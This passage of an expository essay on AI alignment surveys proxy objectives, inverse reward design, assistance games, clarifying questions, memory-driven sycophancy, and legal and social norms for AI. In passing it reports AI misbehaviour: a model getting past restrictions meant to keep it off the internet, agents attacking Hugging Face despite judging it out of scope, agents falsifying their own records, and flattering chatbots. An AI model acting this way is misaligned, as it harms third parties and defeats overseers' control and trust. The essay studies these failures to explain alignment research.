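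One reply is that real machines are finite. Gumbau Mezquita attributes this reply to Melo and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 to restrict AI systems to designs that are guaranteed to stop. Someone could then, in principle, check every case. The reply is correct about decidability but offers little practical help, because there are too many cases to check. A model that reads text as units from a vocabulary of 100,000 could receive 10⁵⁰⁰ different requests that are only 100 units long. Gumbau Mezquita also objects that a certificate for one finite system does not cover that system after it modifies itself.

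This objection applies in a milder form to today's products, because their developers keep changing them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year, and each one required new tests. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that such updates are most likely to hurt performance on requirements nobody wrote down, and a developer is unlikely to have tests for those.

The more important reply is that these are worst-case results. They rule out a procedure that works for every system and every requirement. Großmann accepts that particular systems and properties may still be easy to verify, but argues that worst cases are the right standard for anyone who claims a general guarantee. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further and claims that, under general conditions, impossibility results for perfect safety hold even with a small margin of error. Even if that is right, a developer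 can estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use by sampling from that use, however complicated the system is. The estimate won't rule out rare failures or failures under new conditions.

None of the cases in this section depended on these limits. A modest set of test conversations would probably have exposed the flattery in GPT-4o. The complexity results are no reason to skip such a test, but they do count against certifying a system for untested uses because it passed all its tests.

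Guarantees are more realistic for narrow requirements. Großmann gives the example of restricting an agent to a list of approved actions, which a developer can state exactly. Another proposal he discusses, Guaranteed Safe AI, would combine a formal safety requirement, a model of the world, and a program that checks whether the system meets the requirement in that model. Any guarantee would depend on both the requirement and the model of the world being right. The restrictions meant to keep OpenAI's long-running model off the internet worked until the model found a weakness that their designers had overlooked.

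## Can a system go on learning what the person wants while in use?

Tests before release cannot cover every situation a system will meet, so researchers have looked for ways to correct its preference model during use. The person can revise that model from time to time, or the system can treat its objective as uncertain and gather evidence about it, for instance by asking her. Both approaches take some of her attention and rest on assumptions about her or the system that may be wrong.

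### Leaving everything else unchanged

Optimizing an incomplete proxy depletes the attributes it omits, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that must keep those attributes exactly at their starting levels. They set the proxy equal to the person's true value with the omitted attributes fixed at those levels, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value.

This protects the person, but it may not help her. The recommendation feed started at (1, 1, 7, 7), and its proxy was ad revenue plus engagement quality, A + B. If the system must keep diversity and well-being at 7, they take up 98 of the budget of 100. A and B already make the best use of the remaining 2, so the system can't raise the proxy any further.

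The designer can do better by changing which attributes the proxy includes. Suppose she includes only revenue and diversity, and the system leaves the other two attributes unchanged. The system then does best by bringing both to 5, which raises her true value from 16 to 18. If she then switches the proxy to engagement quality and well-being, they also move to 5, and her true value reaches 20, the highest the budget allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure leads to the best outcome more generally, provided each new proxy pairs the attribute where an extra unit of resources would add the most value with the one where it would add the least. The proof also assumes steady or diminishing returns and steady or rising costs.

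In practice, it is hard to hold the omitted attributes constant, because a designer who could list them all could have put them in the proxy. One response is to penalize change in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to predict how the world would look if the system had never existed, then penalize the system for large departures from that prediction. But every useful action changes something, so the designer still has to decide which changes count and how much to allow.

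### Revising the proxy

The person can instead inspect the results at regular intervals. Each time, she keeps the proxy, replaces it or turns the system off.

In the worst case, this gains her nothing. A system might raise revenue, its proxy, by a tiny amount, ε, while lowering well-being by 1/ε. If ε is 0.001, revenue rises by 0.001 and well-being falls by 1,000. More frequent reviews do not solve the problem, because ε could be smaller still. If the person knows only that the system will raise its proxy, her safest choice is to turn it off at once.

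Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for one that the proxy includes, and changes no attribute more than it needs to. The result then depends on which attributes the person names. She should choose those with the highest sensitivity, the value she gains per unit of resources. In the feed, one more unit of an attribute at level s adds 1 to her true value and uses about 2s of the budget, so its sensitivity is 1/(2s).

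| A, B, C, D | Sensitivity of A and B | Sensitivity of C and D | What the designer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 0.5 | 0.07 | Use A + B as the proxy |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Stop |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 0.07 | 0.5 | Use C + D as the proxy |

If the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes, then within some region around the current state, every efficient gain in the proxy also benefits the person. At the start, when a small unit of the budget moves from diversity to revenue, the designer gains 0.5 from the added revenue and loses 0.07 from the reduced diversity. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the gain and loss are equal, and no further exchange benefits her.

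At each review, the designer only has to judge which attributes matter most at the margin, and she never has to write down everything she values. But she does have to notice changes in well-being, which she left out of the proxy because it was so hard to measure.

The guarantee also holds only near the current state, so the system must not change the world faster than she can react. If the feed could go from the first row of the table to the third within a day, a designer who checked it weekly would find much higher revenue and no overall gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the system must not make it harder for her to change the proxy.

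### The stated reward as evidence

A system that treats its reward as final has no reason to expect a revision. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the system instead treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations she had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt and forgets that it might meet lava. If the robot follows her reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

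Inverse reward design starts from a range of rewards that Alice might have intended. The system works out how a robot following her stated reward would behave on the training maps, then scores that behavior under each possible intention. It assumes that Alice is probably good at writing rewards, so an intention becomes more likely if her stated reward would have served it well on those maps. The probability that she would state this reward if she intended w is proportional to exp(βw·φ), where w is a list of weights, φ is the average of the features the robot encounters on those maps (such as squares of grass), and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. The system then uses Bayes' rule to turn these probabilities into a belief about what she intended.

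The system can infer a good deal about grass from Alice's reward, because a different weight on grass would have changed the robot's route in training. It can infer nothing about lava, because the routes would have been the same whether Alice wanted the robot to avoid lava or didn't care. Since the system remains uncertain about which she intended, it can plan cautiously by sampling possible intentions and choosing the route with the best worst-case result across them.

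The travel assistant could have used the same method. Suppose it had considered weights of −150, 0 and 150 on refundability, all of which fit the company website, where every fare was refundable. With a refundable fare as the baseline, flight A would have scored −550 under all three weights, and flight B would have scored −320, −470 and −620 respectively. Because B's worst score is lower than A's, the assistant would have booked A, the flight the traveler wanted.

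But the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a non-refundable fare, B scores −470 whatever the weight, while A scores between −700 and −400, so the assistant books B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem and compared several baselines. The average features from training worked best, probably because their test maps were much like the training maps. They expect the right baseline to vary with the situation.

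The test maps were 5% lava. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate signal for each type of terrain. It also avoided lava in a harder version, where it had only fifty raw measurements per square and no lava detector. It did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

A robot that cautiously avoids unfamiliar terrain will also miss unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold. The method can also fail if its set of possible rewards leaves out the intended one, and it assumes that designers make random errors rather than systematic ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key.

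### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a system learns what the person wants while it acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined this as a game between a person and a robot that receive the same reward, which depends on a goal only the person knows. At each step both act, and the robot updates its belief about the goal from what the person does. The robot earns the reward only when the person gets what she wants, so it has a reason to find out what that is.

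The person also has a reason to make her goal clear. Ordinary methods of learning from behavior assume that she acts as she would if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting this way is not the best strategy in an assistance game. She may do better to take an action that is slightly worse in itself but teaches the robot a lot. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a simulated person and robot cooked together, and the robot had to work out which recipe the person wanted. The pair earned more reward when the person chose actions to teach the robot and the robot interpreted them as teaching.

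Whether a system should ask a question depends on what the answer could change. Suppose the travel assistant assigns a 50% chance that refundability is worth $150 to the traveler and a 50% chance that it is worth nothing.

| Assistant's choice | If worth $150 | If worth nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book A | −400 | −550 | −475 |
| Book B | −470 | −470 | −470 |
| Ask, then book the better flight | −400 | −470 | −435 |

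If the assistant doesn't ask, its best choice is B, which averages −470. Asking first improves that average by $35, so the assistant should ask if the question costs the traveler less than $35 in time and annoyance. If it were already 95% sure that she valued refundability, her answer would rarely change its choice. The question would then be worth only $4, and if it cost her $5, the assistant should book A without asking.

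Letting a person correct the assistant's choice can cost less than asking her first. Suppose the airline will hold flight B for a day without charge, and a correction costs the traveler $5, the same as a question. If the assistant reserves B and tells her, she has to correct it only half the time, so the average cost is $2.50 and reserving first is slightly better than asking. Asking would be better if the purchase of B were immediate and final.

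*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies similar reasoning to a robot that a person can turn off. A robot that is uncertain about her goal can gain by letting her decide whether to turn it off, because her choice is evidence of what she wants. This gives the robot a reason not to obstruct her, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive remedy requires. But making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it less able to help her.

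### From small examples to Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings, usually with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in the block-building video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, they earn a point, and each mistake loses one.

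A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, nearly everything the assistant tried was wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the builder's next moves, then uses those predictions to search for a good sequence of actions.

With a simulated builder, the assistant completed about 26% of the house by placing or removing blocks, and the builder's own actions fell from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper contributed only about 3% and saved the builder almost no work.

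The researchers also had 16 people each build the same house four times after a practice round, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with an expert human helper. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

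The study shows that an assistant can infer a detailed goal by watching someone pursue it. But the participants had a complete plan in front of them, and few people who ask for a business plan or a new website know what they want in that much detail. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their method with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to the game.

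They suggest training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the conversation had accomplished it. The assistant would have less reason to deceive the user, because fooling her would not fool the judge. However, the judge's score would still be a proxy, and the assistant could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as happens with reward models.

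*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a system can be guaranteed to learn over many rounds. In each round, the person has a preference that the assistant can't see. She acts, the assistant responds, and both receive the same reward. The researchers compare the total reward with what the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

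Efficient learning methods can eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that best total. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share. The shortfall per round from this 63% shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If the person and assistant agree beforehand on a kind of code, four times as many rounds are enough to halve the shortfall.

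These guarantees require the person to follow a learning procedure of her own. They also require the assistant to observe the true reward after each round, whereas a real assistant usually sees only a rating or a reply. Her preferences may vary from round to round, but they cannot depend on what the assistant did earlier.

### Do language models ask when they should?

Current training does little to encourage chatbots to ask what the person wants. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually rewards a single response, so a question that would improve the next answer may earn less reward than a confident guess.

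Agents often do much better when they ask questions, as on the SWE-Clar benchmark. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), an earlier test of coding agents, found that interaction improved performance on incomplete requests by up to 74% over working without it. But the models had trouble distinguishing incomplete requests from complete ones, so they could not be relied on to ask when it would help.

This weakness appears even in simple tasks. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) asked three models that process images and text to identify the object a speaker meant. The models often failed to ask for clarification when uncertain, even though they had been told to. In a similar experiment, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that models asked more often as instructions became more ambiguous, and that their questions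 nearly always named the piece in doubt. But the models had trouble deciding when to ask, because their stated uncertainty poorly predicted when they were about to choose the wrong piece.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that explicitly weighs asking against acting, much as in the flight example. A language model lists several things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation. The system then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks a question only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking by enough to make asking better than acting now.

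In simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences to draw on. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than a system that always asked. In a separate question-answering test, it asked less often when the user could correct its answer afterwards, just as the travel assistant should ask less often if it can hold a seat.

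Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra effort to write a better answer rather than to consider whether they had understood the request.

REVOIR still missed more than 40% of the preferences, and both tests used language models as simulated users, which may be more patient and consistent than people. The researchers checked their question-answering simulator against human judges, who agreed with it on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. The researchers regard tests with real users as an important next step.

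A study with human participants, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), suggests that models can learn to ask better questions. After training, the assistant asked fewer yes-or-no questions and produced results closer to the intended reference. It also used about 1,420 fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) per round because it did much less internal reasoning, although it gave the user 131 more tokens to read per round.

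The right amount of questioning also varies between people and occasions. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes how to train a single model to adjust how much it asks according to a penalty for asking, stated in its prompt. Someone in a hurry could set a high penalty, and someone planning an expensive trip could set a low one.

### What the person cannot supervise or answer

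An agent may make far more decisions than anyone can review. If it asked a person about 200 small decisions in a day and each answer took a minute, she would spend more than three hours answering. She would probably start approving things without reading them, and her answers would then be poor evidence of what she wanted.

Asking only when the answer matters reduces this burden. Impact limits can also protect things nobody is watching, if the developer knows how to state those limits. But a system uses its current picture of the person and the situation to choose its questions, so it won't ask about a possible harm it has overlooked. A rule that requires the system to get approval before certain actions, such as making a payment, does not depend on the system noticing its own uncertainty.

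A person may also be unable to answer. In the assistance games described above, the person knows her goal and the system doesn't. But if the agent had asked the shop owner to list her requirements, she couldn't have included a rule against double charging, because she didn't know the timed-out payments had gone through.

Liu and colleagues designed TiGanEval around this difficulty. Their agents could question the simulated user at any time, but the user did not know all of the requirements. Planning before acting did not close the gap either. In such cases, an agent has to investigate before it asks. In the owner's case, once the agent had found the completed charges, it could ask her something she could answer, for example whether each order should be charged only once.

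### When the model of the person is wrong

Learning during use can make a system confidently wrong. Suppose the assistant again treats the traveler as noisily rational and tries to learn from her 6 a.m. bookings. She actually prefers the later flight by $50, but the assistant starts out considering it equally likely that she prefers the early one by $50. With β at 0.02 per dollar, each early booking multiplies the odds that she prefers the early flight by e, or about 2.7, and each late booking divides them by the same amount. After nine early bookings and one late one, the assistant's odds are e⁸, or nearly 3,000 to 1, that she prefers the early flight.

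By then, the assistant is nearly certain of the answer, so it calculates that asking is worth only about two cents. Uncertainty about the goal protects the person only while the system also allows that its model of her behavior may be wrong.

Laidlaw and colleagues found a related problem in Minecraft when they compared eight models of the human builder and trained an assistant on each. In two of the models, the builder chooses nearly the best action. These two predicted real players' actions poorly, built much faster than real players, and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of real players with planning.

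Developers can therefore reduce this risk by checking their model against people's behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues had only 18 recorded sessions from five people, yet the resulting assistant helped participants in their later study. But imitating behavior more accurately would not solve the traveler's problem, because even a perfect prediction of her bookings would not show which were mistakes.

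The assistant could get better evidence by asking how she felt after the flight, or whether she would like a reminder of how early she would have to get up. It could also keep the probability that its model of her is wrong above a set minimum, so that a run of similar choices could not rule this out. REVOIR performed reasonably well when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it with an inattentive simulated user, but inattention is a milder problem than a consistent bias.

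### Memory and flattery

A question is more worth asking if the assistant can remember the answer and use it in later tasks. When the assistant was 95% sure that the traveler valued refundability, asking was worth only $4 on one booking. If the same choice will come up ten times and the assistant remembers her answer, asking is worth about $40. REVOIR would miss most of this benefit because it looks only one step ahead. A remembered answer can go out of date or apply to only some of her trips, so she should be able to see and change it.

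Knowing more about a user can also make a model more likely to agree with her. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that user profiles stored in memory were associated with more agreement sycophancy, in which a model sides with the user when it shouldn't. Contexts that revealed more about the user also led models to mirror her views. But memory profiles did not increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it was bad at building them, and user contexts did not increase it in GPT 5.1.

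*OP-Bench* (2026) distinguishes several forms of this. A model may accept a false statement because it fits the user's profile, or endorse an exaggerated value judgment. It may also confirm a memory that isn't in its records. If the traveler said, "You remember that I always fly from the smaller airport," an assistant with no such record should tell her so.

A profile may increase agreement because it gives the model information about this particular user, or just because it is a personal description. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses an experiment that can separate the two explanations. A model answers the same question with no profile, with the user's own profile and with the profile of a very different person, each time without any earlier conversation. If the wrong profile increases agreement as much as the right one, the increase does not depend on the model having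 learned anything accurate about the user.

Defenders of personalization can reply that a system can adapt to a person without repeating her opinions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* recommends that a model in political discussions recognize the user's views and introduce other perspectives where appropriate. The traveler's assistant can remember that she prefers refundable fares and still tell her when one is a bad deal.

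Whether a system goes on learning what the person wants depends largely on the feedback it learns from. If an assistant learns from immediate approval and has a record of what pleases each user, it can fit its flattery to that user more closely than ChatGPT could when OpenAI used ratings from its users as a whole. A developer could instead ask the traveler after her trip whether the advice was good. That feedback arrives later and covers fewer conversations, but by then she knows whether she needed the refund.

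## Can law and shared norms supply what the person left unsaid?

People who hire someone leave most of their wishes unstated and rarely have to answer many questions about them. Both sides rely on laws and customs they already know. Some researchers have proposed that AI systems use the same sources to fill the gaps in their instructions.

### How people complete their contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield emphasize that a contract includes more than its written terms. If the parties disagree about an ambiguous word or a case they never discussed, a court can interpret the word or supply the missing term. Often they don't need a court, because they share a sense of what people in their position owe each other. For example, neither side of the agreement to deliver peas has to write down that the peas must not be rotten.

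Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward only for moving them. Later, a vase of water appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't penalize this. A worker whose contract pays her for each box and doesn't mention vases would walk around the vase. If she knocked it over, her employer might charge her for the damage or fire her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel guilty.

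In effect, her contract has an implied term against breaking the vase. Implied terms protect her too, since nobody would expect her to finish the job if her employer locked her out. Both sides can roughly predict how a neutral third party would settle such questions, so they can accept the risk of leaving the contract incomplete.

Employers sometimes do better by not tying pay to measured performance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who considered whether to pay teachers according to test scores. Such pay would draw effort away from goals that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. The designer of a tutoring program could likewise weaken its reward for quiz scores, but the program would then need another source of information about what good teaching involves.

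### Learning to predict disapproval

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need outside support of this kind. They consider writing a community's norms into the system as impossible as writing a complete contract, so they don't propose it. Breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, but even then it may be wrong if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. A general instruction to change the room as little as possible would not distinguish these cases.

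Instead, the system would learn to predict how people in the relevant community would judge an action in its context. It would then count their expected disapproval as a cost. One simple way to write this is

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λP(s, a),

where R is the reward the designer wrote, P is the predicted probability that the community would judge the action wrong, and λ is the weight the system gives to that judgment. Suppose that walking around the vase costs the robot 2 points and λ is 50. If the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that people would condemn breaking the vase, the expected penalty is 45 points, so it walks around. In a medical emergency, that chance might be only 2%. The expected penalty would then be 1 point, and the robot would take the direct route.

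If λ is too small, the robot breaks the vase even when it correctly predicts that people will object. At λ = 2, for example, the expected penalty in the ordinary case is only 1.8 points, which is too low to change the robot's choice.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that penalties such as lost wages or a bad reputation are hard to apply to an AI system. They suggest that a built-in loss could serve the same role as guilt and shame in people. They cite research showing that very young children criticize anyone who breaks the rules of a game the children have just learned. But they offer a research program rather than a working system, and don't explain how to set λ or keep it stable during training.

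Learning a community's norms also differs from learning one person's preferences. The traveler whose assistant booked the wrong flight valued a refundable ticket at $150, and the assistant couldn't have learned that figure from any custom. A custom might still have helped, because most people expect to be told before someone buys them a ticket they can't cancel.

### One speed limit, fifty-two programs

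The speed-limit experiment that Nay cites shows why it is difficult to write norms down as exact rules, even for a familiar law. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the researchers recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute, and 52 programmers separately wrote programs to issue tickets. Some programs issued none, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

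To see how the results can differ so much, suppose the sensor takes a reading every second and the car spends ten minutes slightly above the limit, spread over three stretches of road. A program that penalizes every reading above the limit issues 600 tickets. One that treats each stretch as a single offense issues three, and one that allows a margin of five miles per hour issues none.

The posted speed limit doesn't determine which program is right. Police catch only a fraction of speeding drivers and usually overlook small excesses, so nobody had needed to define an offense that precisely. The test car also went over the limit on hills when its cruise control was set to exactly that speed.

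Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes programmers who had to decide whether their traffic enforcement programs would follow the letter of the law or its intent. All but one told the researchers they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, and the exception wanted a backdoor for herself. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues later argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) for keeping some inefficiency in automated enforcement, partly to avoid perfectly enforcing laws written on the assumption that enforcement would be lenient.

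The experiment is good evidence that a short rule leaves important decisions to whoever turns it into code. It is weaker evidence against rules in general, because a longer rule could have set a margin and defined an offense. The researchers suggested that a committee set standards for such systems. But a committee can only write rules for problems it foresees, and contracts are incomplete for the same reason.

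### Standards and fiduciary duty

*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) proposes giving AI systems legal standards to follow as well as rules. "Do not drive more than 60 miles per hour" is a rule, and "drive reasonably" is a standard. A driver who obeys the rule may get a dying passenger to the hospital too late, but the standard lets her take the emergency into account.

Rules usually take more work to write than standards, but people find them easier to follow, because someone following a standard can't be sure beforehand that a court will agree with her. Nay argues that the reverse is true for AI. Teaching a standard to a model takes a lot of work, but the model can then apply it easily in situations nobody listed. This is plausible for situations that resemble past cases. In a new kind of case, though, the model still has to guess how a court would decide, and the person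 it acts for bears the loss if the guess is wrong.

Nay considers a client who asks an AI financial adviser to maximize her expected wealth at retirement. The adviser adopts an extremely risky strategy, because a small chance of an enormous fortune can raise the average. The designers then change the goal to maximizing the probability of a comfortable minimum. A later client becomes rich on paper, but her adviser has bought assets she can't sell without destroying most of their value. Each instruction left out something the client would have thought obvious.

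For the third version, Nay adds an instruction to "serve as a fiduciary to me." A fiduciary, such as a lawyer, doctor, company director or investment adviser, has a legal duty to act in another person's interest, even in circumstances that person never discussed. Nay argues that this short instruction conveys a lot of information because courts have evaluated hundreds of thousands of actions by alleged fiduciaries. In his view, legal language is more consistent than everyday language and carries more context than computer code.

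A fiduciary standard would probably have helped in some of the cases described earlier. An agent acting in the shop owner's interest would check what had happened to the timed-out payments before charging customers again, and a travel adviser would mention visas. But the standard doesn't reveal what a particular client wants. A good human adviser asks when the client plans to retire and how much risk she can tolerate, and an AI adviser would have to ask too.

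Fiduciary duty also varies in strength. Nay notes that a trustee has significant obligations, while a stock index provider has a more tenuous duty to people who invest in funds that track the index. He expects more advanced AI systems to resemble trustees. A developer would therefore have to specify which kind of fiduciary a system should be.

Another advantage, according to Nay, is that people could keep judging systems more capable than themselves. Judges already decide disputes about technologies they do not fully understand. But they need reliable evidence, and METR found that some of the agents it investigated had falsified parts of their own records.

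### An early test of fiduciary judgment

Nay also tested whether language models could predict how courts would judge a fiduciary's conduct. He started with more than 18,000 US court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most extensively. OpenAI's language model text-davinci-003 converted each opinion into a series of steps, each describing a situation, an action, and whether the court's view of the action was positive, negative or unsure.

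In one step, a bank left members of its retirement plan in funds that cost more for identical management services, and the label was negative. The model then reviewed its own output, and Nay dropped opinions where the model wasn't confident that the result was useful. Just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each.

Nay gave three models the situation and the action and asked them to predict the court's judgment. He used only steps labeled positive or negative. The two labels were about equally common, so a model that always gave the same answer would have been right about half the time.

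| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy when confidence was above 50 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| curie (2020) | 27% | No confidence scores |
| text-davinci-002 | 73% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 | 78% | 81% |

Nay describes curie's result as worse than random. But the models could also answer "unsure," which was never correct in this test, so guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%.

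The higher scores are weaker evidence of legal understanding than they appear. The most accurate model also produced the labels, so it may have repeated its own mistakes. Paralegals had not finished checking the data, and Nay called the results provisional. Some descriptions also gave away the answer. In one, the bank "failed to monitor the Plan's investments," which sounds like misconduct even to a reader who knows nothing about fiduciary law.

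The test is mainly of historical interest, because developers have since replaced all three models with much more capable ones. Researchers have also built collections of social norms for use with language models, but Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, report that the effect of these collections on alignment has been little studied.

Nay goes further and proposes training systems on such judgments, a method he calls reinforcement learning with legal feedback. Courts would then provide the evidence of good conduct, in place of ordinary people's ratings. But the predicted judgment would still be a proxy, and optimizing hard for it could favor conduct that looks loyal in a written description but isn't. Court opinions are also an unrepresentative sample, because relationships that go well rarely lead to lawsuits.

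### Written principles for models

Developers already use written principles much like standards. In Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of principles, and developers train it on the resulting comparisons. Stanczak and colleagues compare this to how legal systems turn a society's values into enforceable policies. They write that developers have adapted principles from documents such as the UN's declaration of human rights, gathered them from the public, or relied on their own instincts.

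In its Model Spec, the published rules for its models, OpenAI tells them to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. This works as a standard because it doesn't list the things people leave out. When the shop owner asked for "a retry module to pay again," she intended to collect each payment once. A model following this standard should look for that intention before writing the code.

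Writing a principle down does not ensure that a model will follow it. In April 2025, for example, ChatGPT flattered users against OpenAI's own rules. A written principle can still help. Liu and colleagues found that coding agents met more unstated requirements when told to treat the request as evidence of what the user wanted, though they still missed many.

General principles also leave room for disagreement. Stanczak and colleagues give the example of a ban on "harmful bias," in which the meaning of both words depends on context. In contract law, an independent court can settle such a dispute, which makes incomplete contracts workable. A developer usually writes its own principles, decides what they mean and trains the model to follow them. A user who thinks the model has misread a principle can complain to the company, but she has no neutral third party to turn to.

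### Where law and custom run out

Nay accepts that AI systems will also need ethics to guide them on the many questions that law leaves open. For example, a user who shares a weak business plan may have no legal right to a chatbot's honest opinion. A developer could fill some of these gaps by applying fiduciary duty more widely, but the system would then be extending the law beyond what courts have decided.

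Customs also vary from place to place and change over time. Stanczak and colleagues describe a model that recommends a bar in a region where alcohol is prohibited. They report that existing models mostly reflect Western values because of their training data. A model trained mainly on text from before the COVID-19 pandemic might treat remote work as unprofessional, although many industries now accept it.

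Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield anticipated this problem when they proposed that systems learn to read a community's norms rather than store a fixed set. Stanczak and colleagues also want models to keep adapting as norms change, but they acknowledge that even updating a model's factual knowledge is difficult. They also recommend that systems stay somewhat uncertain about which goals matter. In their example, a tutoring system that is certain it should minimize a student's failures might keep giving her exercises that are far too easy after she starts poorly.

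A system that fills every gap in a person's instructions with local norms will serve her badly whenever she differs from most people around her, even if it understands those norms accurately. She may disagree with her neighbors or belong to several communities with different customs. Norms are therefore safer as defaults that she can see and override.

Law also reflects who had the power to make it. Nay concedes this but argues that law is still the most legitimate source available, because surveys, paid labelers and developers' own beliefs lack an authoritative way to combine people's views. The objection about power matters most when a system uses public law as a record of a whole society's values. It matters less when a client chooses to have an adviser act as her fiduciary, although judges and legislators still decided what that duty involves.

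A system may also correctly identify a norm and fail to act on it. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned that the attack was outside its intended scope and continued anyway. Nay's test could not have revealed this failure, because it had models judge other people's conduct rather than act. Stanczak and colleagues cite Millière's related criticism that current training produces "shallow alignment," in which models imitate normative patterns without understanding them.

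Stanczak and colleagues respond partly by questioning the comparison with contracts. The comparison implies that a principal and an agent have a clear agreement, which experts can gradually complete, and this draws attention away from who sets the terms. Stanczak and colleagues want the people affected by a system to help decide what it should optimize and to keep revising that decision. They deliberately leave the technical details to later research, so their paper does not test whether this would work. Wider participation could give a system better norms to follow, but it probably would not have stopped the agent that attacked Hugging Face.

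## How does aligning a system with one person differ from aligning it with many?

Hugging Face would have had just as much reason to complain about the attack by OpenAI's agents if OpenAI had wanted it. Anyone judging a system therefore needs one standard for how well it serves its principal and another for how it affects everyone else.

### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or organization that creates and runs it, regardless of its effects on others. They call it socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. These terms correspond closely to Nay's human-AI and society-AI alignment. In the notation used earlier, direct alignment involves a single value U(s, a) for each action in each state, while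 social alignment involves a separate value Uᵢ(s, a) for every person i, and these values often conflict.

Either kind of alignment can succeed while the other fails.

| | Socially aligned | Socially misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Directly aligned | Tim's phone calls his brother, who is glad to hear from him | Mark's feed increases engagement, as he wants, and also polarization |
| Directly misaligned | A seller asks for false sales claims, and the system describes the goods honestly | Ted's résumé screener discriminates, although he wanted it to be fair |

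Ted's screener fails in both ways, because unfair discrimination is also among the harms to others that Korinek and Balwit list. In one version of Mark's story, he finds out that his feed has greatly increased political polarization, but he changes nothing. The feed does what he wants but harms other people. The version described earlier differs only in what Mark wants. There, the polarization dismays him, so the feed fails him too.

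Fixing one kind of misalignment can worsen the other. If a developer made the honest sales system obey the seller, direct alignment would improve, but customers would be worse off. Nay similarly expects that, all else equal, making a system more reliable for a few people will make it less safe for the world, for example by raising the risk that it serves a small and powerful group.

### Externalities, conflict and standing

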